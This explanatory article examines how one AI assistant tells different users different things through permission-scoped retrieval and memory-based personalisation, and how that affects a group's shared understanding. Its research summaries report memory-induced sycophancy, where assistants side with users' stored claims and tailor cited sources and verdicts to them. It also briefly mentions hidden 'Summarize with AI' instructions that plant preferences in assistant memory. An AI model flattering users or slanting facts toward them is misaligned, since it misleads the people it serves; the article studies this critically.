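# When one AI assistant tells different users different things: the effect on a group's shared understanding

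## What does it mean for one assistant to give its users different partial pictures?

An AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model to answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Many people can use the same assistant, and companies often provide one for all their staff. These people share an interface and usually a model. But before the model replies, the software around it adds information specific to the person asking, such as notes from past conversations, standing instructions, location, and the documents that person may open. This information, called the user context, differs from person to person, so the answers can differ too.

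Suppose Ana in engineering, Ben in sales and Chloe in finance have to agree on a launch date for a new product. Each separately asks the company's assistant whether it can launch on 1 March. Four documents are relevant. All three employees can open the launch plan, which gives 1 March as the date. Only Ana can open a report on a test that the product failed, only Ben can open the record of what his team has promised to customers, and only Chloe can open the memo announcing a budget freeze.

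All three answers give the planned launch date. Ana's also mentions the failed test, Ben's adds that customers are expecting the product, and Chloe's includes a warning that there is no new money to spend. Each answer is true to its sources but incomplete. When the three meet, each has a well-founded view of the launch, but none of the answers mentioned that their views rest on different documents.

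Some products already work this way. OpenAI's *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT* describes a feature that searches a firm's connected apps, such as Slack and Google Docs, and gives ChatGPT access only to what the person asking may already view. The list of who may read a document is its access control list, and a search that stays within those lists is called permission-scoped retrieval. Few firms want an assistant that shares salary files with every employee. But an assistant's memory, its stored notes about a user, could produce a similar split without any permissions. Even if all three employees could open all four documents, an assistant with notes on Ben's interest in customers might tell him about the promises first and leave out the freeze.

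Companies have always kept some documents from some of their staff, but an assistant can make it harder for people to notice what they haven't seen. When Ben looked things up by hand, he knew he had read the sales folder and not the finance folder. Now he asks the assistant a question about the whole company and gets a finished answer, which he could easily take for the company's full answer.

### Four ways in which answers can differ

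Not every difference between two answers matters to a group. The table shows four kinds, as they might appear in the launch example.

| Kind of difference | Ana's answer | Ben's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | "The plan sets the launch for 1 March." | "Launch is planned for 1 March." |
| Style | A terse list of dates | The same dates in two friendly paragraphs |
| Selection of true facts | Planned for 1 March; the product failed a test | Planned for 1 March; customers are expecting it |
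| Contradictory claims | The product failed its test | The product passed its test |

Random variation doesn't depend on who is asking. A language model builds its text piece by piece, and normally draws each piece by chance from a range of likely ones, so one user can ask the same question twice and get two answers. This within-user variation should disappear when the model's "temperature" is set to zero, so that it always takes the most likely piece, but in practice some remains. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that 1,000 identical requests about the physicist Richard Feynman, sent to an open model at temperature zero, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 pieces. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", neither of which would mislead a reader. The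 texts differed because the load on the server varied. The number of requests the server handles together changes the order in which it adds up rounded numbers, and the tiny numerical difference that results can change which word the model picks.

When an assistant searches before it writes, chance can also affect which sources it uses. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) audited Reddit Answers, a tool that searches and summarises discussions on Reddit, by submitting 10,000 questions three times each. Two runs of the same question used exactly the same posts in 41.8% of cases for questions from large communities and 24.6% for those from small ones. When the posts differed for a large-community question, typically only about a quarter of all the posts used in the two runs appeared in both. The answers were still close in overall meaning, with a median similarity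 of 0.91, compared with 0.33 for answers to different questions from the same community. But two answers could easily score as similar even if one left out a decisive fact, such as a failed test.

Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, tested how much of the difference between answers comes from chance and how much from the documents. They asked one model 400 general-knowledge questions, twice with each of two collections of web pages, the larger containing the smaller. Answers drawn from different collections disagreed in meaning in 21.1% of comparisons, but answers drawn from the same collection disagreed in 10.9%, so the documents accounted for only about half of the disagreement. About three quarters of the repeats with the same collection differed in exact wording, so most of what changes on a repeat is phrasing. On 40 of the 400 questions, the model gave the same answer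 twice from the small collection and a different answer twice from the large one. For example, it twice named a ship as *The Devastator*, then twice as *The Executor*. Ning and Li were studying what happens when a company enlarges a search index, so their two collections are only a stand-in for two employees' permissions, but in both cases one model answers the same question with different documents within reach.

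For a group, the important difference between chance and permissions is that only permissions depend on who is asking. Ana is as likely as Ben to get the odd answer by chance, and either of them may discover the variation by asking again. But Ben's permissions don't cover the budget freeze, so his answers will never include it, however many times he repeats his question.

Differences in style matter least, because if Ana gets a list and Ben gets paragraphs, they still hold the same facts. Tone and substance can also change separately. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that tailoring a model to its user brings it closer to the user emotionally, while the effect on its independence of judgement depends on role. But tone can also affect what readers understand. A cheerful answer can make a failed test sound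 unimportant, and two people who have read about the same test may then disagree about how serious the failure was.

In the launch example, the assistant tells users different true facts, which can divide them even though nothing it says is false. *The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) reports a similar experiment, though it involved no AI. In it, 1,261 people read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up and said whether it should merge with another school. Some read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral fact. Others read the neutral fact and only one side's three arguments. Those who read only the case for merging recommended it 33 percentage points more often than those who read both sides, and those who read only the case for staying separate recommended merging 32 points less often. Yet people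 who had read only one side rated their information as just as adequate, and were slightly more confident in their recommendation (0.71 against 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1). They also guessed that about two in three people would decide as they had.

The study gave paid online volunteers a single invented dilemma, and colleagues who know each other's jobs may be more suspicious. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that Ben would notice what is missing from his answer. He would probably also expect Ana and Chloe to agree with him.

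Contradictory claims are different because at least one of them must be wrong. They can also come from the user context. Suppose Ben once told the assistant that engineering had fixed the fault. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) reports that models drawing on a user's history often follow the user's earlier statements rather than the truth, so the assistant might now tell Ben that the product passed. This is close to sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. The same study used a language model to simulate users learning facts, and these simulated users ended up with less accurate knowledge when a personalised model taught them. The simulation does not show whether people would do as badly.

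Ana and Ben can discover a contradiction by comparing their answers. Different selections of true facts are harder to notice because they don't conflict, and a fact-checker could approve every sentence in all three launch answers. Selection can also produce a contradiction. If the assistant ends each answer with a verdict based on the facts it selected, it tells Ana "no" and Ben "yes" about the same launch.

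### What it means for a group to know something

"We all know about the launch" could describe several situations. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) distinguishes them for networks of computers, and its definitions work equally well for people.

A group has distributed knowledge of whatever follows from its members' combined knowledge. Ana, Ben and Chloe have distributed knowledge of all four documents and of anything that follows from them. For example, if repairing the fault costs money, the failed test and the budget freeze together rule out 1 March, though neither does so alone. The group then has distributed knowledge that 1 March is ruled out, even if none of them has thought of it.

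Mutual knowledge is what every member knows, whether or not they know that the others know it. The planned date is mutual knowledge among the three, since it appeared in all their answers. Common knowledge asks for more: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The date would become common knowledge if a manager read it aloud with all three in the room. (Linguists sometimes use "mutual knowledge" for this stronger state.)

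Everyone in a group can know a fact without knowing that the others know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student has heard that the instructor will be late, but each may think she is the only one who has. When one student says so openly, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but they all learn that the others know too. In the encyclopedia's entry *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), a woman emails two friends separately to say that she will be in town. In a second version, she writes to both in one message. Both friends learn the same fact either way, but only the joint message lets them treat it as shared.

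A conversation with an assistant is like the separate emails. Even if Ana, Ben and Chloe received the same answer word for word, none of them would have seen the others receive it. They could still infer that their answers matched if they all knew that the assistant gives everyone the same answer, just as travellers can rely on a printed timetable without watching each other read it. Once answers depend on the reader, nobody can infer this, even when the answers happen to be identical.

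Halpern and Moses describe a parallel in computing. If several processors base everything they know on one common memory, distributed and common knowledge coincide, because all the processors have the same information. If each processor has its own memory, the two kinds of knowledge can differ. A company assistant looks to its users like a common memory, but it works more like a set of separate memories when its answers depend on each user's permissions and personal notes.

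### Epistemic fragmentation

The term for this condition, epistemic fragmentation, comes from research on advertising. *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting* (Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2021) compares a printed newspaper with its website. Readers of the printed paper can be certain that everyone else with a copy sees the same advertisements, but readers of the website cannot, because the site picks advertisements for each visitor using data such as browsing history and inferred interests. Two people can visit the same page and see different advertisements, and neither knows what the other saw.

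Milano and colleagues define a consumer's "personal context" as personal information about that consumer, such as interests, values and place of residence, together with the content that the platform shows them. Offline, other people can see some of both. Online, each person's context is hidden from everyone else, and Milano and colleagues call this lack of shared context epistemic fragmentation. In an article for The Conversation, Milano contrasts it with the London Underground, where commuters pass the same posters and can see that others have defaced one. The original concern was that people who never see an advertisement cannot complain about it on behalf of those who do.

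Milano and colleagues say that the idea extends to other systems that filter and personalise information online, and Milano and Prunkl apply it to automated profiling in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*. It also fits assistants well. The first part of Ben's personal context is roughly his user context, and the second is the answers he reads. In one respect the idea fits assistants even better than advertising, because an advertiser usually shows the same advertisement to many people, while an assistant may write a paragraph that only one person ever reads.

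*The Verification Crisis* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for the erosion of the factual basis that a society shares. One of the 21 experts surveyed feared that people would "stop believing in the possibility of truth altogether." That is a different problem, and the narrower sense is the useful one for the launch. Ana, Ben and Chloe may trust the assistant completely, with good reason, and still be unable to see what the others have read.

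"Atomisation", which *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) presents as one possible future, is closer to fragmentation. In that future, communities of belief break up into isolated pairs of a person and an AI, each pair with its own standards of evidence. Fragmentation doesn't require such a drastic change, since it can affect people with identical standards. Even *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which argues for tailored models, concedes that "shared reality and common knowledge may erode" if everyone uses a differently tailored one.

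Giving users different partial pictures differs from putting them in a filter bubble, a term from the debate about social media for personalisation that keeps people from views unlike their own. The two can occur together, but either can exist without the other. Milano and colleagues give the case of a consumer who sees a wide variety of advertisements, and so is not in a bubble, but has no idea what anyone else is seeing. Conversely, subscribers to a single partisan newspaper may read only one side while knowing what their fellow subscribers have read. More varied sources would help someone in a bubble, but Ben could receive a dozen more documents, half of them arguing against the launch, and still not know that Chloe's answer mentioned a budget freeze.

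## How much do an assistant's answers change with what it knows about the user?

An assistant's notes on Ana, Ben and Chloe could leave them with different understandings of the launch even if all three could open every document about it. How much the notes change the assistant's answers depends heavily on what the notes contain and which model is used.

### From a conversation to an answer

A remark in one conversation reaches a later answer in four steps. While drafting an email, Ben mentions that he would love to launch in March. The software around the model writes a note, "Ben wants a March launch," and stores it with his account. When he asks weeks later whether the product is ready, the software retrieves the notes that seem relevant and places them with his question in the model's context, which is all the text the model reads before it replies.

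The model draws its answer from the distribution p(answer | question, user context), which gives the probability of each possible answer given the question and the user context. If Ana and Ben type the same question but their contexts differ, the model draws their answers from two different distributions. These may be almost the same, for instance when neither user's context is relevant to the question, or they may be very different.

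OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists what memory can draw on: past chats, saved memories, standing instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT searches all of these sources only when the extra context is likely to help. Memory can also change the wording of a web search, for example by adding a user's diet to a search for restaurants. It can therefore affect both which pages the search finds and what the model does with them.

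Users can see only part of what shaped an answer. A "Sources" list may appear below a reply, but OpenAI warns that it may be incomplete. The list also disappears when a conversation is shared through a link, so if Ben sends Ana his answer this way, she can read it but can't see the notes used to write it.

ChatGPT creates most of its notes about users without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 people, mostly in the United States and Europe, who had requested their ChatGPT data under European privacy law and donated it to research. Dash and colleagues searched the user's message before each entry for words such as "remember", "store" and "add to memory", and found an explicit request in 84 cases, or 4%. ChatGPT had created the other 96% unprompted. A keyword search can miss a request in unusual words, so the figure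 is approximate, but *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that almost the same share, 95.36% of 7,051 memory updates, was unprompted.

Dash and colleagues judged 84% of the notes to be directly grounded in what the user had said. But 52% contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure in career decisions. Notes like that can affect how an assistant gives advice as well as which facts it picks. OpenAI has since automated the process further. In June 2026, the technology site Thurrott reported that a new version of ChatGPT's memory updates itself in the background from the user's chat history, which OpenAI calls "dreaming". In its post on the system, OpenAI named three marks of good memory: carrying useful context forward, following the user's preferences and staying up to date. The list doesn't include keeping answers accurate or consistent between users.

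An assistant's notes about a user can also be wrong. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about an invented person and set them tasks such as writing a dating profile or describing the person's apartment. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims about the person went beyond what the three facts could support. Describing an unseen apartment encourages a model to invent details, so ordinary memories are probably more accurate. But in a small pilot with two invented people, most of the models kept adding guesses to a stored profile, and those that added them fastest almost never removed one. They had been instructed to preserve earlier entries, which must have contributed. A guess in the profile can influence later answers just as a fact would.

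### Why training can turn memory into sycophancy

An assistant could remember that Ben works in sales without causing harm, and the memory would often be useful. It becomes a problem when what the assistant remembers about him changes its answer to a question whose answer doesn't depend on him. *PersistBench* (2026) defines memory-induced sycophancy as cases where the right response would be neutral and factual, but stored beliefs or attributes shift the response towards the user's own view.

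The cause is probably how companies train assistants. In a common method, people choose which of two answers they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant then learns to write answers that this model scores highly. If people slightly favour answers that agree with them, the assistant learns to agree with users as well as to be right. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes a paper in Science in which users rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality and were more willing to use the same model again. The paper called this a "perverse incentive" for developers.

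An invented example shows how memory can change an assistant's answer. Suppose the evidence on the launch is mixed, and the scoring model gives "wait" 6 points for accuracy and "launch" 5, then adds 3 points for agreeing with the user. An assistant with no information about the user can't tell which answer would earn the extra points, so its best choice is "wait". If its notes say that Ben wants a March launch, "launch" scores 8 for him and "wait" scores 6. If its notes on Ana mention her worries about the fault, "wait" scores 9 for her and "launch" scores 5. The same assistant, trained on these scores, therefore gives Ben and Ana opposite advice about the same evidence.

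Ben could have caused the same thing by stating his opinion in the question, but then he would at least know he had done so. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that when an assistant has memory, a belief the user expressed in an earlier conversation about something else can sway its answer.

Experiments suggest that an assistant is more likely to side with a user's claim after saving it in a note. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested AI agents, assistants that can carry out tasks with software tools, in 32 combinations of model and surrounding software. In all 32, the agents sided with the user's claim more often once they had saved it, and the overall rate rose to 68.1%. In a test on one model, correcting the stored note worked better than correcting the agent in conversation, as would be expected if later chats can see only the note.

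*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested how memory affects sycophancy, using three memory systems, five families of models, and artificial conversations in which users voiced plausible misconceptions about science, medicine and morality. Memory increased sycophancy in every condition, by up to 40% compared with giving the model the conversation itself. A likely reason is that the memory systems tended to save short snippets of what the user had said and drop the context that corrected it. If Ben says that engineering has fixed the fault and the assistant replies that the test report shows otherwise, the system may save only Ben's claim.

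### How to separate the user from chance

Chance alone would make Ana's and Ben's answers differ somewhat. To find the effect of the user context, a researcher has to ask the same question several times for each user and subtract the within-user variation:

effect of user context = B − W

Here B is the average difference between answers to different users, and W is the average difference between repeated answers to the same user. Any measure of difference works, as long as it is the same for both.

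A simple measure counts two answers as different if only one of them mentions the failed test. Suppose the assistant mentions the test in 90% of its answers to Ana and 50% of its answers to Ben. Two of Ana's answers then differ 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) and two of Ben's differ 50% of the time, so W, the average, is 34%. One of Ana's answers differs from one of Ben's 50% of the time, so B is 50%. The effect of the user context is B minus W, or 16 percentage points. Someone who compared only one answer from each would find a mismatch half the time and could easily attribute all of it to personalisation, although chance accounts for about two thirds.

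The same subtraction works for other causes, such as the two document collections that Ning and Li compared.

For a feature that is either present or absent, B − W always equals the square of the gap between the two users' rates, here 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A researcher can therefore report the gap itself, 90% against 50%, which is easier to understand. This still requires repeated answers, because one answer isn't enough to estimate a rate.

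### What one remembered sentence did to an assistant's sources

In April 2026, CJR wrote that no study had directly tested how personalisation affects the news sources that chatbots present. Hagar (2026) has now tested this in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*. He built TRACE, a software package that changes one part of an AI agent at a time and records everything the model reads and does. He used it to ask six models five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, such as which party would win the Senate and whether fraud was likely to play a role.

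Each question came with ten fixed search results: three from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist ones, three from right-leaning ones, and one article with a false claim or conspiracy theory. The model could open and read any of them. Because the results never changed, memory could affect only what the model did with them. In a commercial product, memory might also change the search.

In nine of the ten conditions, Hagar inserted a short memory just before the question, hidden from the user and without instructions on how to use it. Each memory contained one detail about the user: that they were a Republican, a Democrat, a college professor or a real estate broker; liked a particular left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning publisher; distrusted the mainstream media; or kept a houseplant on their desk. The tenth condition had no memory. Hagar ran every combination of model, condition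 and question ten times, 3,000 trials in all, and compared each answer with one produced without a memory from the same results in the same order.

He measured whether the first three articles cited included one from the preferred publisher, and whether the answer cited the misinformation article anywhere. He also scored the political balance of the first three citations as the number of right-leaning articles minus the number of left-leaning ones, divided by the number cited. The score ranges from −1 (all left-leaning) to 1 (all right-leaning). The table gives the average change across the six models.

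| Memory | Outcome | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes a left-leaning publisher | Publisher in first three citations | +33.0 points | 28.7 to 37.7 |
| Likes a centrist publisher | Publisher in first three citations | +32.7 points | 28.0 to 37.3 |
| Likes a right-leaning publisher | Publisher in first three citations | +39.0 points | 34.3 to 43.7 |
| Republican | Political balance | +0.125 | 0.081 to 0.166 |
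| Democrat | Political balance | −0.035 | −0.072 to 0.002 |
| Distrusts the media | Political balance | +0.123 | 0.085 to 0.161 |
| Distrusts the media | Misinformation article cited | +6.3 points | 2.7 to 10.0 |
| Keeps a houseplant | Political balance | +0.013 | −0.025 to 0.051 |

A preference for a publisher had by far the clearest effect. When its memory included a user's preference for a right-leaning publisher, GPT-6 Astra put that publisher among its first three citations in 78% of answers, up from 24%. The Claude models changed less, because they already cited around seven of the ten articles and mostly moved the favoured one up the list. The GPT models cited only about three, so adding one source could mean leaving another out.

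Someone who likes Reuters may be glad to see more of it, but a preference in an assistant's memory may not have come from the user. CJR reports that Microsoft's security researchers found 31 companies using hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons to tell assistants to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend its products first. Hagar's result suggests that planting a preference this way could work.

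The political notes had smaller effects. The Republican note moved the citations to the right by about as much as swapping one left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. The Democrat note's effect was too small to distinguish from chance in the main comparison, but Hagar found a slight shift to the left when he compared it with the houseplant note instead. All six models already leaned left without any memory, which he suggests may have limited any further shift in that direction. Based on the two averages, the citations given to a Republican and a Democrat would differ by about 0.16, or roughly one swapped source in every four answers.

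The occupation notes tested whether models would guess a user's politics from their job. American professors are mostly Democrats, and real estate brokerage is among the most Republican occupations, but neither note had a statistically significant effect. The average shift for brokers was small and to the left (−0.03).

The houseplant note is a placebo, used to test whether any extra sentence in memory would change the citations, regardless of its content. On average, it had no detectable effect on any of the outcomes. Results for single models should still be read cautiously, because with Claude Opus 5.5 the houseplant note moved the balance to the right by 0.133, more than the Republican note did (0.073).

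The 6.3-point average rise in misinformation citations under the media-distrust note came largely from one model, Opus 5.5, which cited the misinformation article in 54% of its answers, up from 24%. Fable 5.1 rose from 6% to 20% and Sonnet 5.5 fell from 26% to 20%, but both changes could be due to chance. The three OpenAI models never cited these articles. The count includes citations that criticised the article, and almost all the additional citations came after the first three sources. The note expressed distrust of the media and also said the user was developing a theory about problems with the election's integrity, and Hagar's design can't separate their effects.

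Real memories are longer and messier than one sentence, and commercial assistants combine them with other instructions, so the effects in those assistants could be larger or smaller. Hagar also measured which sources the models cited, not the content of the answers. If Ana's answer cites PBS and Ben's cites Fox News, both might still learn the same facts about the Senate race.

### Do different people get different facts?

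In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much the facts in a model's answers change with the user. They asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, such as gun control, vaccines and housing costs. They repeated each request for 100 invented people drawn from a dataset modelled on the US population. The prompt described each person's age, sex, education, occupation and other details. This kind of user context is simpler than memory because the model receives the description with the question and doesn't have to retrieve it.

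To compare two answers, the researchers converted each into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which measures how closely they point in the same direction and equals 1 when the directions are identical. The average similarity across all models was 0.8555. Grok-4 had the highest average, at 0.9137, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest, at 0.6719. Answers about the US trade deficit were the most alike, and answers about housing costs were the least alike.

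These scores alone can't show that the persona made a difference, because they also include chance variation. As a control, Banyas and colleagues had each model answer one question about genetically modified food 100 times for the same persona. For 20 of the 25 models, answers to different personas were less alike than repeated answers to one persona, as expected if the persona affects the answers.

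But the control used a single persona and a single topic, genetically modified food. Answers on that topic were more alike than average even across personas (0.872), so comparing this control with the average for all 15 topics would exaggerate the effect. And when Banyas and colleagues compared the names of organisations, places and people in the answers, only 14 of the 25 models varied more between personas than within one, which is about the number expected by chance.

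Cosine similarity also reflects differences that aren't factual, such as style. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers about whether the US–Mexico border is secure fell into two groups, one for adults and one for users under 21. The younger users got simpler explanations with analogies, such as comparing border documents to a library card. This difference in style lowered the similarity score, whether or not the facts also differed.

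Qwen3-Max's answers to the same question also formed two groups. Some began with facts about border enforcement and others with the border's length and geography. The users who got enforcement first were 39 years old on average, and the others were 21. This difference is closer to the selection of true facts that could divide Ana and Ben, but a similarity score can't distinguish it from a change of style.

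The measure can also rate contradictory answers as similar. "The product passed its test" and "the product failed its test" have the same subject and nearly the same words, so their embeddings can be very similar. Comparing names wouldn't help, because both sentences could name the same laboratory. A better test would split each answer into claims and check which of them the other answer leaves out or contradicts.

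ConsistencyAI therefore gives reasonable evidence that describing the user changes the answers of many models, but it doesn't show how many facts change. Banyas and colleagues similarly conclude that the answers differ mainly in emphasis, and much less in which people and organisations they mention.

### What happens with real users

Tests with invented personas and one-line memories don't show whether real people's conversations have the same effect. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chatbot use from 38 American students, who sent an average of 90 messages each. They then gave several models either a student's full conversation history or a memory profile, which was a model-written summary of the student based on that history.

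One study tested for flattery using ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten cases, the forum had decided that the writer did. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the writer had done anything wrong. Without any user context, 30% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers and 36% of Claude Sonnet 4's were sycophantic. Memory profiles raised these rates by 45 and 33 percentage points, respectively. GPT-4.1 Mini's rate started at 73% and rose by 16 points, while GPT-5.1's showed no significant change.

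Some of the increase in sycophancy may have little to do with the user. Jain and colleagues also gave the models artificial conversations on general subjects, with no personal details. These raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro, so any long context seems to make some models more likely to agree. The memory profiles also came with an instruction to personalise, and Jain and colleagues suspect this mattered more than the students' information. If so, a company could reduce the effect by changing the instruction, while keeping the memory.

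If an assistant flatters Ana, Ben and Chloe by telling each of them they are right, the harm to the group depends on whether they disagree. Perspective sycophancy, Jain and colleagues' term for a model presenting a subject from the user's own point of view, threatens shared understanding more directly. To test for it, they asked two models to explain a possible government policy on each of ten political topics, with and without a student's conversation history. The students then rated on a four-point scale how well each explanation matched their own views.

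On average, the history made no significant difference to these ratings, but it did when the model could work out the student's politics. Explanations for students whose views the model had described very accurately scored about a quarter to half a point higher than those for students whose views it couldn't infer. This modest shift comes from conversation histories. Jain and colleagues didn't test memory profiles on this question.

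The students also rated the two explanations differently in 48% of pairs. This figure corresponds to B without W, so it may overstate the effect of personalisation. The students never rated two explanations that the model had written without their history, so nobody knows how often chance alone would have produced a difference.

The largest of these studies, Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), looked at how personalisation affects people over time. It asked participants to talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five days. One group's chatbot remembered nothing between sessions, a second group's received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third group's received a profile based on a long questionnaire. The analysis covers the 992 people who completed all five days.

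Participants in all three groups grew to feel closer to the chatbot and rated it as more competent and useful. These changes were about the same with and without personalisation, although both personalised groups noticed that the chatbot knew more about them. Personalisation also had no detectable effect on how many impossible suggestions people accepted from the chatbot in a final task. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure explains many of the changes better than personalisation does. However, every group talked to a chatbot, so the study can't separate the effect of exposure to AI from the effect of discussing one's relationships and answering questions about them for five days in a row.

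There were exceptions. The rate at which people revealed personal details rose faster from day to day if their chatbot had memory, and these people also accepted somewhat more of its plausible suggestions. After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than the group without personalisation. The memory group's chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on by then, so this reluctance may have come from the instruction to personalise. Jain and colleagues suspected the same of their own results.

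These results are compatible with Hagar's, because a model can cite different sources for two people without either feeling closer to it. In addition, the participants were asking about their own relationships, where answers ought to differ from person to person and a group usually has no shared set of facts.

None of these studies measured whether two real users end up believing different things. Hagar and Banyas and colleagues compared texts that no user had asked for. Jain and colleagues asked students whether an explanation matched their views, but say they didn't examine whether such explanations change political beliefs over time. Akbulut and colleagues asked about closeness, advice and disclosure, but not about beliefs on factual matters. The closest evidence is the simulation in *When Personalization Misleads*, where a language model played the learners. To measure the effect on people,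 researchers would need to have pairs of real users ask an assistant the same factual question, with its memory of each user switched on. They would then ask both users what they now believe and compare them with pairs whose assistant had no memory.

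## How do permissions divide what colleagues are told?

An assistant's notes about Ben only make some answers more likely than others, but permissions keep the budget freeze out of every answer he gets unless someone has copied the memo's contents into a file he can open.

### From the question to the answer

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into programs such as Word and Teams, is a well-documented case of permission-scoped retrieval. Microsoft describes how it handles a question. Suppose Ben asks it in a private chat whether the company can launch on 1 March.

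Ben has signed in to his work account, so the software can check which files he may open. Copilot uses a service called Microsoft Graph to search only the company emails, chats and documents that Ben's account may view. It adds the relevant material to his question, a step called grounding, and sends the whole text to the language model. The model writes an answer from that text, and Copilot shows it to Ben.

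The system filters out documents a user isn't permitted to see before the model receives them. Because the model doesn't receive the budget memo when it answers Ben, nobody can trick it into revealing the contents to him, but it also can't tell him that something is missing.

Two people with identical permissions may still get different documents because, according to Microsoft, searches of the Graph also use personalisation and "social matching". In February 2024, on a Microsoft event page posted by Heather Poulsen (2024), a customer asked how to handle complaints from users who had the same access as a colleague but got a different response to the same prompt. Jeremy Chapman of Microsoft replied that there would always be slight variation, and that two people asking about the same file in new sessions should get "somewhat comparable" responses. This is a fair explanation for people with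 equal access, but if Ben has heard it, he might also attribute a missing document to chance.

### Why the gap is hard to see

Companies can build specialised versions of Copilot, called agents, and connect them to chosen folders in SharePoint, Microsoft's workplace file-sharing system. According to Microsoft, if a user can open the agent but not one of its folders, the agent's answers to that user leave out the folder's contents. Microsoft says on a troubleshooting page for Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, that a user who lacks permissions gets no results and no error, so "it appears as if no documents were found."

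Someone with no access may get a reply such as "I'm not sure how to help with that," which suggests that something went wrong. Ben can open two of the four launch documents, so his search succeeds and the answer he gets reads like any other. He is less likely to notice that information is missing than someone who can open none of them.

Counting the sources might not help Ben either, because agents of this kind write their answers from only the top three search results. If his search skips the test report, the next file he can open takes its place, and his answer may rest on three sources, as Ana's does. Even a director who can open all four launch documents would get an answer based on at most three of them.

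One reason to keep quiet about hidden documents is security. A notice about them would reveal to Ben that they exist, and a title such as "Budget freeze" would give away the secret itself. Any notice about differing answers faces this problem. But security doesn't explain every silent omission. If an administrator turns off web search for the whole company, agents designed to use it carry on without it and report no error, according to Microsoft's *Add knowledge sources to your declarative agent*. Telling users that web search is off would reveal nothing confidential.

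### Three rules for the same four documents

Copilot's private chat answers from whatever the person asking may read, which could be called the asker rule. A company could instead choose an audience rule, under which the assistant uses only documents that everyone in the conversation may read, or an open rule, under which it may use everything. The table applies each rule to the launch, assuming the assistant treats Ana, Ben and Chloe as being in one conversation and finds every document it is allowed to use.

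| Rule | Documents behind the answers | Each person gets | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asker | Ana: plan and failed test. Ben: plan and customer promises. Chloe: plan and budget freeze | Two of four | Everyone has a different partial picture |
| Audience | The plan | One of four | Nobody's answer contains a warning |
| Open | All four | Four of four | The assistant reveals three restricted documents |

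Under the audience rule, the three colleagues get the same incomplete information. The assistant can use only the plan, which gives a launch date of 1 March, so it tells them nothing about the failed test or the budget freeze. They might quickly agree on a launch that their combined knowledge rules out. Adding people to the conversation can only reduce what the assistant can use. If a fourth colleague joins who can't open the plan, the assistant has nothing left to use.

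Under the asker rule, each of the four documents reaches someone, but the group has to put them together in discussion, as in what psychologists call a hidden profile. Under the open rule, everyone would learn without that effort that the product needs a repair and that there is no new money to pay for it. But Ben and Ana would also read a finance memo that Chloe's department chose to restrict.

Some agents already follow the open rule for part of their material. If Chloe builds an agent and links it to the memo in SharePoint, Ben still can't see the memo's contents. Microsoft's *Add knowledge to an agent* warns that if she uploads a copy instead, anyone using the agent can see them, whatever the permissions on the original. Microsoft gives a similar warning for its simpler Agent Builder, and adds that uploaded files aren't covered by information barriers, which companies use to keep certain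 groups of staff apart. However, if the file carries a sensitivity label and Ben lacks the necessary rights to files with that label, he can't use the agent at all. So Ben might learn about the freeze from one agent but not from another, depending on whether a colleague linked a file or uploaded it.

### When other people will read the answer

In a private chat, the asker is the only audience, so the asker rule and the audience rule give the same result. They differ when the assistant writes something for other people. If Ana asks it to draft an email to Ben and Chloe about the launch, only the asker rule lets it mention the failed test.

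Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper from Microsoft, argue for the audience rule, under which an assistant uses only material that every participant may read. For an email, the participants are the sender and all the recipients, including anyone copied in. For a document with several authors, they are all the people who can read it. Bhatt and colleagues want the software to check the access control lists before any text reaches the model. Scanning the finished answer for secrets instead can't guarantee confidentiality, because a scan may miss some.

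The rule leaves room for human judgement. If Ana reviews the draft before it goes out, the assistant may ask for her consent to include the test result, but if it sends emails on its own, it must leave the result out. Microsoft's preview version of Copilot in Teams group chats has a similar step. When others lack access to the sources, the asker sees the response privately first and can approve it. This step could matter a great deal for the launch, because Ana understands why her colleagues need to know about the failed test, while an access control list records only that they can't open the report.

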